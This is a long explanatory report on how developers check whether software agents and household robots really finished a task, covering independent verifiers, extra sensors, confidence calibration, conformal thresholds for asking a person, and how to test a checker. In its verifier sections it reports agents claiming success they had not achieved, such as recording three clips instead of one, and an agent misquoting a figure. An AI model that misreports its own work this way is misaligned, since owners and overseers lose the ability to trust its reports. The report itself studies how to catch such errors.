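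## Which methods make a check more independent?

Developers can give a verifier evidence the actor didn't use, write the verifier's requirements without knowing about the attempt, or use a different model as the judge. They can also keep the actor's model as the judge and train it to judge better. Each method removes some shared errors and leaves others.

### Reading the computer again

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues described in October 2026, collects its own evidence after a software agent has stopped. Its model first explores the computer to find what programs it has and where they keep their data. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and chooses checks for each one. It can take a new screenshot, read a file, query a database or search the log of the agent's actions. All its commands come from a fixed, read-only list, so the check can't alter the work.

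The software, not the model, then labels each piece of evidence. A file's contents or a screenshot from after an action count as *attested* evidence, because they show the state of the computer. The agent's message that it has finished and a screenshot from before an action are only *asserted* evidence, since the screenshot shows at most what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't prove that the agent met a requirement.

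In VeriCUA, a requirement passes if attested evidence from something lasting, such as a saved file, supports it. It fails if two separate checks contradict it. The verdict is "success" if every mandatory requirement passes and "failure" if any of them fails. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

In one test, a user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers accepted the report, but VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, which contradicted it.

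Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler verifiers on three sets of tasks. One saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a checking script that a model wrote for each task. In each cell below, the first number is the share of failures accepted and the second is the share of successes not accepted.

| Tasks | Final screenshot | Model-written script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
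| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% / 25.0% | 25.9% / 21.9% | 13.9% / 28.7% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% / 30.3% | 16.9% / 15.2% | 7.7% / 12.1% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 40.0% | 21.7% / 27.5% | 5.4% / 40.0% |

VeriCUA halved false acceptance on OSWorld compared with the final-screenshot judge, even though all three verifiers used the same model as the agents they judged, Gemini 3 Flash.

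The team counted abstentions as "failure" verdicts, which lowers the false acceptance rate. VeriCUA abstained on 22% of the 361 OSWorld attempts. The published rates imply that about 37 of these were failures and 42 were successes. VeriCUA accepted about 17% of the failures it did judge. That is still well below 27.9%, although the attempts it left undecided were probably harder than average.

The benchmark's labels also contain errors. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld attempts that the official script marked as failures, but the team found the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Correcting the labels would lower VeriCUA's false acceptance rate, and perhaps those of the other two verifiers.

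#### What made the difference?

To measure what the file and database reads contributed, the team ran VeriCUA on phone tasks using only the screen. It accepted 3 of 41 failed attempts with or without the reads. Without them, it recognised 58% of successes instead of 88% and abstained on 55% of attempts instead of 18%. On these tasks, the reads mainly helped VeriCUA confirm successes. Its strict rules about evidence probably kept false acceptances low, though 41 failures are too few to rule out that the reads also helped.

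Access to the computer isn't enough by itself. The model-written scripts could also read files and databases, but on OSWorld they accepted almost as many failures as the final-screenshot judge. Sun and colleagues explain that if a model writes a script without first exploring the computer, the script can check the wrong place for the result.

Combining different kinds of evidence also helped more than repeating the same check. In another test on phone tasks, combining several runs of the usual file and database checks helped only modestly. Including a run that examined screenshots raised agreement with the official results to 87%, and it helped even when the total number of runs stayed the same.

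When VeriCUA can only study a recording, it can't recover files that weren't saved, and its advantage is much smaller. On 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, its balanced accuracy was 86.3%, while a single call to the same model scored 88.2%. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 68.3% and the single call scored 65.2%.

Fresh reads prevent errors that come from trusting the agent's report or a misleading screen. They don't correct a misread instruction, because the model still determines what to look for.

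### More sensors for a robot

A robot can't look up the position of a mug in a database, so any new evidence has to come from its sensors. A second camera can provide some, but the measured gains are mixed. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes a failure detector trained on simulated robot attempts. Its accuracy was 90% with one viewpoint and 88% with two.

A camera's position can matter more than the number of cameras. In *ROVER*, every method for following a robot's progress did worse with fixed cameras beside the robot than with a camera on its wrist, probably because the outside views were sometimes blocked. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a system that uses camera images to choose a robot's next movement. From one viewpoint, it succeeded in 65 of 70 trials, and all five failures involved a banana that looked small and distant and was in the gripper's shadow. The system can average its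 scores across several cameras without retraining, though choosing a movement is a different task from judging a finished one.

Graesser and Xu show Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 using several views to decide whether a pen is in its holder. They tested single-view and multi-view success detection on different examples, so their scores don't show how much the extra views help.

A second camera can correct an error caused by a blocked view, but it is less likely to help a model that mistakes a sugar bowl for a mug.

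#### Touch and force

Touch gives a robot direct evidence of contact, which camera-based detectors often miss. *CoTacWAM* (2026) reports an offline test of a system that combines vision and touch. The system recognised contact correctly in 99.91% of samples when it used both its touch pads, and in 92.22% when it used only its wrist input. The test covered whether the robot was touching something, not whether it had finished its task.

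The same system has a separate failure detector, a small neural network that receives the recent history of forces and movements. A plug meets resistance both when it slides correctly into a socket and when it hits the panel beside it, so a sudden force isn't enough to show a failure. The detector has to determine whether the pushing is making progress, and it reports a failure only if its score stays above a threshold for some time.

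The developers trained this detector separately from the robot's policy, on contact and movement events they had labelled. That should reduce errors that come from shared training. But if the detector and the policy use the same touch pads, a faulty pad could cause errors in both.

Other studies measured how touch affects task success, not the accuracy of verdicts. In *LuxTac* (2026), adding touch to a camera-based policy raised successful peg insertions from 6 to 13 out of 15. When the robot had to sort smooth cubes from dotted ones, successes rose only from 5 to 6, perhaps because the dots were too fine for the sensor. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) also reports smaller gains in placing objects than in tasks that depend on contact. Touch would therefore probably be more useful for confirming that the robot has grasped the mug than for showing where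 the mug ended up.

*Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on an industrial robot system, gives other examples of evidence that cameras miss. Contact forces can show whether a grip is stable, and vacuum pressure can show whether a suction cup has a reliable hold. The paper doesn't report how much these signals improve verdicts.

#### Sound and depth

Researchers were combining sensors for this purpose before vision-language models became common. In *FINO-Net* (2020), Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues trained a detector on colour images, depth measurements and sound. It reached 98.6% accuracy on their 229 real recordings, and adding depth and sound to the colour images significantly improved its performance. *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (2023) also covers different kinds of failure, including collisions, missed objects and spills.

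Sound could reveal that a mug had fallen behind the cabinet, where no camera could see it. But the 229 recordings came from one robot, and FailBench showed that a detector can do badly on data other than its developers' own. The 98.6% result is therefore evidence that sound and depth are useful, but not an estimate of performance in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Writing the requirements before seeing the attempt

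Better evidence helps little if the verifier checks for the wrong thing. The Universal Verifier, a system for web agents that Rosset and colleagues described in April 2026, writes its rubric from the instruction alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. The model tended to write requirements that were lenient or that matched what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for. The team therefore separated writing the rubric from scoring, so that the attempt can't influence the initial rubric.

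A rubric can also be too strict. In one task, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by one of its performers. An older rubric required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The attempt scored 5 points out of 9 and failed. With a rubric limited to the user's request, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

For each requirement, the verifier rates every screenshot for relevance and examines the most relevant ones. This makes it less likely to miss a detail in the middle of a long recording. It also scores the rubric twice, first using only the agent's record of its actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an unsupported claim. In one such case, an agent reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

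The Universal Verifier returns one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on the result. The first is

process score = points earned / points available

The process score leaves out requirements that turn out not to apply, such as the price of a window seat on a flight that doesn't exist. The outcome score is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that chooses the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome, as would a robot that does everything correctly but finds the drawer jammed. Another step checks for unrequested side effects, such as adding a product to the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times.

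#### How much of the gain comes from the model?

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues created CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 attempts by a web agent called Fara-7B, with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 of the attempts, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. The team measured agreement between a verifier and people with Cohen's kappa:

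κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The original comparison gave the Universal Verifier a newer model than the other two verifiers, so the team also tested those two with the same model it used, GPT-5.2. The table shows the results for outcomes. Each pair of percentages gives failures accepted, then successes rejected.

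| Verifier and model | In-house: errors | In-house: κ | Browserbase: errors | Browserbase: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 0.31 | 60% / 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 0.43 | 28% / 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 0.44 | 40% / 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 0.33 | 26% / 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 0.64 | 8% / 31% | 0.58 |

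The Universal Verifier still agrees with people most often when all three use GPT-5.2, but its lead over WebVoyager in κ shrinks by roughly a third to a half, from 0.33 to 0.21 on the in-house attempts and from 0.45 to 0.22 on the Browserbase ones. When all three use the same model, its lead in balanced accuracy on the Browserbase attempts is small, about 80% to 77%.

Most of the drop in false acceptance came from the newer model. On the in-house attempts, switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its false acceptance rate by 35 percentage points, and the Universal Verifier's rate was nine points lower than that. A good rubric can't fully compensate for a weak judge. In another test, GPT-4o scored attempts using rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written, and it still accepted 34% of the failures.

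#### Agreement with people who have seen the verdict

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The Browserbase κ of 0.58 supports this, but it is based on labels that annotators confirmed or changed after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. With the annotators' initial labels, κ was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between annotators. The verifier also rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators had first judged successful.

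The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. Some of these changes corrected real mistakes, as when an annotator who had approved an agent's choice of the cheapest car noticed that a cheaper one was still visible in the results. But people can defer to a confidently worded explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Using these labels to compare verifiers gives the Universal Verifier an advantage, because the annotators saw only its reasons.

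The team measured successive versions of the verifier against the in-house labels while designing it, so the near-zero false acceptance rate may rise on new tasks, as it did on the Browserbase attempts.

Writing the rubric first keeps the attempt from influencing it, but the rubric may still not match what the user meant. If the verifier uses the same model as the actor, both may misread the instruction in the same way. These results don't measure that risk, because the actor was Fara-7B and the judges were other models.

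### Using a different judge

A judge from another model family is less likely to favour the agent's errors, though models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

Sun and colleagues used judges from other model families to check benchmark labels for errors. They found 81 recordings on which VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official label. The first judge received the instruction, the agent's log and up to ten images, but not the verdict or the label. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's on 51 recordings and the label on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. A second judge's verdict matched VeriCUA's on 34 of the 51 recordings it could decide.

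These results are useful for choosing which labels a person should recheck. They don't prove that VeriCUA was right, because two models can misread the same recording. The other judges may also not have been given an image in which VeriCUA had found evidence.

#### Written rules

A written rule removes the judge's tendency to approve unclear work. If a rule requires a saved file to contain 960 in a particular cell, a persuasive report from the agent doesn't change the result. Checking the same file twice will also give the same answer.

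But a mistake in the checking rule affects every attempt, as the faulty OSWorld labels show. If the actor's own model wrote the rule, the rule can also repeat that model's misreading of the task.

#### A separate model for the plan

A separate model can also check a robot's plan before the robot moves. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), GPT-4o proposed plans for moving coloured blocks with a small robot arm. Another model, trained on a simulated copy of the workspace, predicted how the scene would look after each step. A critic then scored how well the predicted scene matched the goal, and the robot chose the plan with the best score.

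The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with this check and in 32 of 60 with GPT-4o alone. But GPT-4o alone chose a correct plan in 56 of its trials, so the check had few plans to improve. Most of the gain came from fewer failures in carrying out a correct plan, which fell from 26 to 10. Both versions used the same gripping and placing skills, so better plans explain only part of the gain.

The quality of the separate model matters too. When Eze and Crick used a weaker model to predict the scenes, approved plans succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for unapproved plans. Even with the better model, a check before the robot starts can't detect later failures, such as a mug slipping out of the gripper.

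### Training a model to check its own answers

A model can give better verdicts without retraining if it states its expectations first, compares two possible answers or receives a cropped image. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead retrained three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family.

Each model wrote eight answers to every maths problem in a batch, and a program compared them with an answer key. The team selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers and asked the model that wrote them to judge each one. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct verdicts but not for solving problems. For comparison, the team trained other copies only to solve problems.

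The team then had all the models judge solutions from a different model. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training in judging helped all three models, but the gain shrank sharply with model size. For the 7B model, it beat training in problem-solving by less than one percentage point. These figures measure plain accuracy on another model's solutions, not how much less often each model accepted its own errors. The smallest model also reportedly became much better at checking its own work.

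Training the models to judge even helped them solve problems. On average over six maths tests, the 7B model solved 38.4% of problems after training only as a judge and 38.9% after training only as a solver, but the judge-trained version used about a quarter as much text. Training the models to solve problems didn't reliably improve their judging, and it made the 3B model worse at it. A developer who improves a robot's ability to do a task therefore can't assume that its self-checks will improve too.

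This training can reduce shared errors because the answer key supplies information from outside the model. But after training, the model still uses the same weights and the same evidence for both jobs. The team also discarded problems on which all eight answers were wrong. That saved effort on problems that were probably too hard, but it also removed the model's most persistent errors from the training data. Similarly, a robot's training data would leave out every kitchen where it always makes the mistake of putting away the sugar bowl.

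The experiments covered only maths, and the team says it is an open question whether the benefits extend to tasks with images. A household robot would also need a substitute for the answer key, such as a person's labels or a reliable sensor.

### What a more independent check costs

The published costs come from different tasks and computers, so they give only a rough idea of the differences.

| Check | Published cost |
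|---|---|
| *CoTacWAM*'s touch-based failure detector | Small network on the robot's own controller, running during the task |
| Model-written script for a phone task | 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds |
| VeriCUA on a phone task | 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds |
| VeriCUA on a recording with human labels | 345,000 to 378,000 tokens |
| Universal Verifier on a recording with 47 screenshots | 65 model calls, many of them in parallel |
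| Verify2Act | 24 seconds per planning call, compared with 3.4 seconds for GPT-4o alone |

Sun and colleagues recommend their method more for filtering training data and assigning rewards than for interactive use. A developer can wait 97 seconds to learn whether a recording belongs in the training data, but a robot that paused that long after every movement would be frustrating to use.

Some of this extra work can be skipped when a task repeats. VeriCUA spends about half its time writing checks, and it can reuse them for the same task in the same program. Similarly, a robot that puts a mug away every evening could keep its list of requirements and would only need to collect new evidence. Training a model to judge its own answers takes more work at the start but adds no extra model calls to later checks.

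Sensors can respond quickly, but someone has to buy, fit and calibrate them. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, for example, readings from low-cost touch pads shifted when the team replaced the pads.

### Applying the methods to the mug

No study has compared all these methods on one household task, so the order below is a judgement. New evidence comes first because changing the judge or rewording the question can't reveal what is inside a closed drawer.

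| Order | Addition | Failure it could catch | Failure it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picture of the open drawer after the robot lets go | Mug on the floor or behind the cabinet | Sugar bowl that the model mistakes for the mug |
| 2 | Weight and drawer-position readings | Sugar bowl with a different weight, or a drawer left slightly open | Another mug of the same weight |
| 3 | Requirements written from the owner's words before the robot starts | A forgotten step, such as closing the drawer | A misunderstanding of those words |
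| 4 | A judge from another model family | An error specific to the robot's own model | An error that both models make |
| 5 | Training the robot's model on labelled attempts | Mistakes like those in the training data | An unfamiliar object or kitchen |

The first addition needs no new hardware if the robot has a wrist camera. The robot would take the picture after its gripper had opened and moved away. Following VeriCUA's rule, it would treat its own log entry "mug placed in drawer" as a claim, not proof.

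Weight comes second because it can reveal that the robot has picked up the sugar bowl instead of the mug. A household robot can't depend on every drawer having a sensor, but it could estimate an object's weight from the load on its arm. A simple rule could compare this estimate with the mug's known weight before the robot lets go. The arm's position as it pushes the drawer could also help show how far the drawer has closed.

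Writing the requirements beforehand ranks third. It takes little extra effort and the robot can do it while it isn't moving, but even a complete list is only useful if the robot has evidence for each item. A judge from another model family would mainly help with pictures that remain unclear. Training comes last because it needs many labelled attempts, and nobody has shown that the gains in maths carry over to robots.

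If the owner says only "the drawer", a robot with all five additions could still approve putting a mug in the wrong drawer. Only the owner knows which one they meant, and a second model could interpret the instruction the same way the first did.

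## When should the machine withhold its verdict and ask a person?

If a kitchen has two drawers and the owner says only "the drawer", the robot has to ask which one. It may also have to ask when it can't tell whether the mug is in the drawer. Researchers call withholding a verdict *abstention*. VeriCUA abstains by a fixed rule when its evidence doesn't settle a requirement. Many other verifiers produce a score, and a developer has to choose the score below which the robot asks a person.

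### What a confidence score is worth

A verifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. An owner who can tolerate one wrong verdict in ten could then have the robot ask a person whenever its confidence falls below 90%.

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half showing successes and half failures. One measure of confidence was the probability a model assigned to the verdict it chose. The table compares the average of that probability with the accuracy implied by the published error rates.

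| Task | GPT-4.1: confidence | GPT-4.1: accuracy | Gemini: confidence | Gemini: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 97.9% | 60% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Pick up an object | 98.7% | 69% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| Put an object in another | 99.4% | 86% | over 99.9% | 73% |
| Put an object on another | 98.7% | 86% | over 99.9% | 72% |

A robot that used Gemini to judge its work, and asked a person whenever Gemini's confidence fell below 95%, would have asked about fewer than one video in 100. Yet Gemini was wrong about more than a quarter of the videos in every task.

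The probability measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, based on its reading of the images. In one of the team's examples, the instruction was to put a Pepsi can in a basket. The arm put a Coca-Cola can there instead, and the model still judged the attempt a success. If a model misidentifies the can, that mistake won't by itself lower the probability it gives its answer. Probabilities can also be too low. Chen and colleagues' method gave successful recordings an average of about 19%.

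A badly scaled score can still be useful if wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than right ones, because a developer can set the threshold at 99.9%. Saurabh and colleagues found that this tendency was weak. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its error was at most 0.31, and for GPT-4.1 it was indistinguishable from zero on two of the four tasks. Their measure of error also counted mistakes about how well the robot had done the task. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test them to find out.

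### Turning past cases into a threshold

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't take the scores at face value. Suppose a developer wants a verifier to accept at most 20% of failed mug attempts. A person collects nine failures, and the verifier scores each one for how likely it is that the mug is in the drawer. In order, the made-up scores are:

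0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.74, 0.88, 0.97

With n past failures and a permitted false acceptance rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 0.88. The robot reports "done" if a new attempt scores above 0.88 and asks the owner otherwise.

The next failure could score below all nine earlier failures, between two of them, or above them all. If it is the same sort of case as the earlier ones, these ten possible positions are equally likely. Only two of the positions are above 0.88, so the chance of a false acceptance is 2 in 10. This argument works even if the verifier is badly overconfident, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new case could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities.

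The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few cases. With ten past failures, a developer who left it out would choose the eighth score instead of the ninth, and the false acceptance rate would be 3 in 11, or 27%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

With nine failures, the developer can't guarantee a limit below 10%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 failures, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. The limit holds only on average across the sets of failures the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

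Conformal prediction doesn't limit how often the robot asks a person. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, and 60% of those successes score above the 0.88 threshold. It accepts 42 successes and about 6 of the 30 failures, so about 88% of its "done" verdicts are correct. It asks a person about the other 52 attempts, 28 of which had succeeded. With a useless verifier that scored successes and failures alike, the robot could still keep to the limit of accepting 20% of failures, but it would have to ask a person about roughly 80% of all attempts.

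### Asking before acting

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) write in *Robots That Ask For Help* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use conformal prediction for robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, decides before the robot's next step whether to ask a person for help, so it doesn't judge finished work.

A language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the model to choose among the five and records the probability it gives each one. To calibrate the system, researchers labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, and a quantile of these scores, q̂, sets the threshold. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one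 remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For example, if q̂ = 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the drawer under the kettle 0.50 and the drawer by the sink 0.40, both remain, so the robot asks which one the owner means. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.10, it would go ahead without asking.

The user chooses a permitted failure rate, ε. Ren and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration scenarios, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks drawn from the same distribution. For tasks with several steps, they get the same guarantee by calibrating on the least certain step of each task. The proof assumes that people answer correctly, that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

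In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. It asked for help 67% of the time and completed only 76% of the tasks, because a grasp can fail even when the plan is correct. When a different robot sorted toy food in several steps, with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of tasks and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

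The team also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options in the list. It still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. With a weaker model, the owner has to answer more questions to get the same success rate.

### An alarm during the task

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a policy's internal activations while the robot moves. The paper reports that when a policy was failing, its activations tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. The detector is a small network that turns these activations into a failure score. Its training labels recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The network adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's decisions.

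The detector raises an alarm at time t if the failure score s exceeds a threshold that changes during the attempt:

s(t) > μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of past successful attempts at time t, and h(t) is a margin set by conformal prediction. If a new successful attempt is exchangeable with the past ones, the chance that it ever sets off an alarm is at most α.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The mug example does limit missed failures, because its threshold is set from past failures. However, representative failures are harder to collect than successes, since a robot can fail in so many ways.

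On simulated tasks left out of training, a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The developers also tested a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and again left some tasks out of training. In their examples, the alarm went off after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. They calibrated the thresholds on familiar tasks, so the formal guarantee didn't cover the new ones.

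### When the home or the task changes

Exchangeability fails if the calibration cases come from a different setting. Suppose all nine failed mug attempts were in a bright laboratory with an otherwise empty drawer. In a home where the drawer already holds other white cups, most failures might score above 0.88, and the robot would accept them with no sign that the threshold no longer worked.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They added distracting objects or clutter to the scenes, reworded the instructions, and ran the policy again. They used the new attempts both to train the failure score and to set its threshold. The table shows F1 averaged over nine values of α. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

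| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but with π₀ on the real robot, raising an alarm on every attempt got a higher F1 score than either. Constant alarms score well on F1 when most attempts fail, though no owner would want them. At the setting meant to limit false alarms to 10%, SAFE scored only 0.17 and SAFECAST 0.30, which suggests that both detectors missed many of π₀'s failures.

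When Rajaprakash and colleagues added further changes, such as different lighting and table textures, the results were generally worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes and may still fail under changes it hasn't covered.

A robot could instead recalibrate in its owner's home, as Ren and colleagues suggest for KnowNo. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took them about an hour and a half. Collecting failures would take much longer. A robot that puts away one mug each evening and fails one time in ten would take about three months to fail nine times, and almost three years to fail 99 times.

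### Failures that look familiar

If the policy mistakes the white sugar bowl for the mug, its activations may look the same as in a successful attempt, so a detector like SAFE may miss the error.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem even when the calibration cases are representative. Suppose one failure in five involves the sugar bowl. A verifier that accepts all of those failures and rejects every other one still meets a 20% limit on false acceptances. An owner who cares about a particular kind of failure needs a separate limit for it, and enough past cases of that kind to calibrate the limit.

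*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector that uses a world model instead of the policy's internal signals. The world model predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements. A second network reads the sequence of predictions and estimates whether the attempt will fail. Because it considers earlier steps, it can distinguish a mug that is on the counter before a grasp from one that is still there after the robot should have lifted it.

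On simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps, Foresight had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for SAFE. Both numbers are probably optimistic because each is reported at the value of α that gave that method its best result. Foresight's threshold also varies during an attempt, but it doesn't adapt to a new home, and its guarantee against false alarms still requires matching conditions.

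The detector also has to learn how the policy normally behaves. A detector trained on attempts by the policy π₀.₅ had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on another policy, ACT. One trained on ACT scored 0.52 on π₀.₅, almost chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π₀.₅ sometimes recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT doesn't, so a detector trained on ACT may classify a recovery as a failure. They didn't test whether Foresight catches failures that look familiar to the policy. It could still miss the sugar bowl if its own networks confuse the bowl with the mug.

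### What a question costs

A robot that asked about 52 of every 100 chores would save its owner little effort. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a budget for human interventions. A household robot could also save non-urgent questions and ask them together in the evening.

Too many questions can also make the answers worse. In the mug example, 24 of the 52 questions concern real failures. The other 28 are about mugs already in the drawer, so the owner has some reason to stop checking. If the owner checks every time, only the six failures that the verifier accepted go unnoticed. If the owner approves half of the questions without looking, another 12 failures go unnoticed, which triples the total to 18.

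KnowNo's guarantee assumes that owners answer carefully, but the studies of KnowNo, SAFE, SAFECAST and Foresight didn't follow owners at home to check. The nearest evidence is that when Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed their minds, they almost always moved towards the verifier's verdict. It therefore seems safer for a robot to show the owner a picture and ask "What is in the drawer?" than to ask them to confirm that the mug is there.

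A picture of a kitchen can also show people, letters or medicines. The owner may not mind receiving it on their own phone, but remote supervision would show it to a stranger. The robot could ask the owner first and send only the part of the image that shows the drawer. Tests by Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that cropping a picture needn't make it much harder to judge.

### A misplaced mug and a stove left on

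The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong "done" would cause. If q is the chance that the job has failed, L the loss from an unnoticed failure and c the cost of a question, the robot should ask when

q × L > c, or q > c / L

If a question takes 30 seconds of the owner's time and finding a missing mug takes three minutes, the robot should ask when the chance of failure is above one in six. In the earlier example, about one in eight accepted attempts had failed, so a threshold of 0.88 is roughly strict enough.

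Now suppose the robot has been cooking and must check that the stove is off. Most stoves left on do no damage, but a few start fires. If the owner considers the average loss from leaving the stove on equal to 500 hours of their time, the same 30-second question is worth asking whenever the chance that the stove is on exceeds one in 60,000.

A camera-based verifier can't realistically meet such a strict limit. If the robot leaves the stove on after one meal in 100, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.1% of those failures, even if it accepted 60% of the successes. Setting that threshold with conformal prediction would require at least 999 past cases of a stove left on, all from kitchens like the owner's.

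The robot should therefore get better evidence before it relies on a score, such as the position of the knob or the stove's power use. If that evidence is missing or contradictory, it should ask a person immediately, however confident it is. The owner may be asleep or out, so the robot also needs a safe default. It can leave a mug it is unsure about until morning, but it should turn the stove off while it waits for an answer.

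## How can a checker be tested before anyone relies on it?

Whether a robot should rely on its own verifier or ask its owner if a task is done depends on how often the verifier is wrong. A developer has to measure this by comparing the verifier's verdicts with outcomes that someone has checked another way.

### Running the test

The test attempts should come from the same robot, cameras and kind of home that the verifier will work with. The accuracy of the best detector tested by Navasardyan and colleagues varied widely between collections of recordings, so a score on other people's recordings is a poor guide to accuracy in a new kitchen. Generated videos are no substitute for real recordings either. The GE-Sim 2.0 project, described by Wan and colleagues, tested one verifier on real recordings and on a world model's videos of the same tasks. The verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage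 points between the two, which the project attributes to flaws in the generated videos.

Before the test, the developer settles on the verifier's model, prompt and threshold. If the developer changes any of these in response to the results, the next test needs new task attempts, because the verifier is now fitted to the old ones.

A person then determines the outcome of each attempt without seeing the verdict or the robot's report. This person needs better evidence than the verifier has. If both look at the same picture of a closed drawer, both will miss a mug behind the cabinet, and the test will count a false acceptance as a correct verdict. In a trial kitchen, the person can open the drawer to check.

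The developer reports the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, with the number of attempts behind each, then breaks the failures down by kind. The mug verifier's false acceptance rate, for example, averaged 36% but was 67% for sugar bowls.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures how much a check adds by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted work that is good minus the share of all work that is good. For the mug verifier, the gain is 85% − 70%, or 15 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

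### How many failures are enough?

Suppose the verifier rejects all 60 failures in a test. Its true false acceptance rate, a, could still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no false acceptance among n failures is (1 − a)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 failures this is 4.9%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 5%. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives their shortcut, the "rule of three", which sets the limit at 3 divided by the sample size for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 60 failures rises to 7.4%.

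| Failures in the test, none accepted | False acceptance rate could still be | Attempts needed if the robot fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 33 |
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
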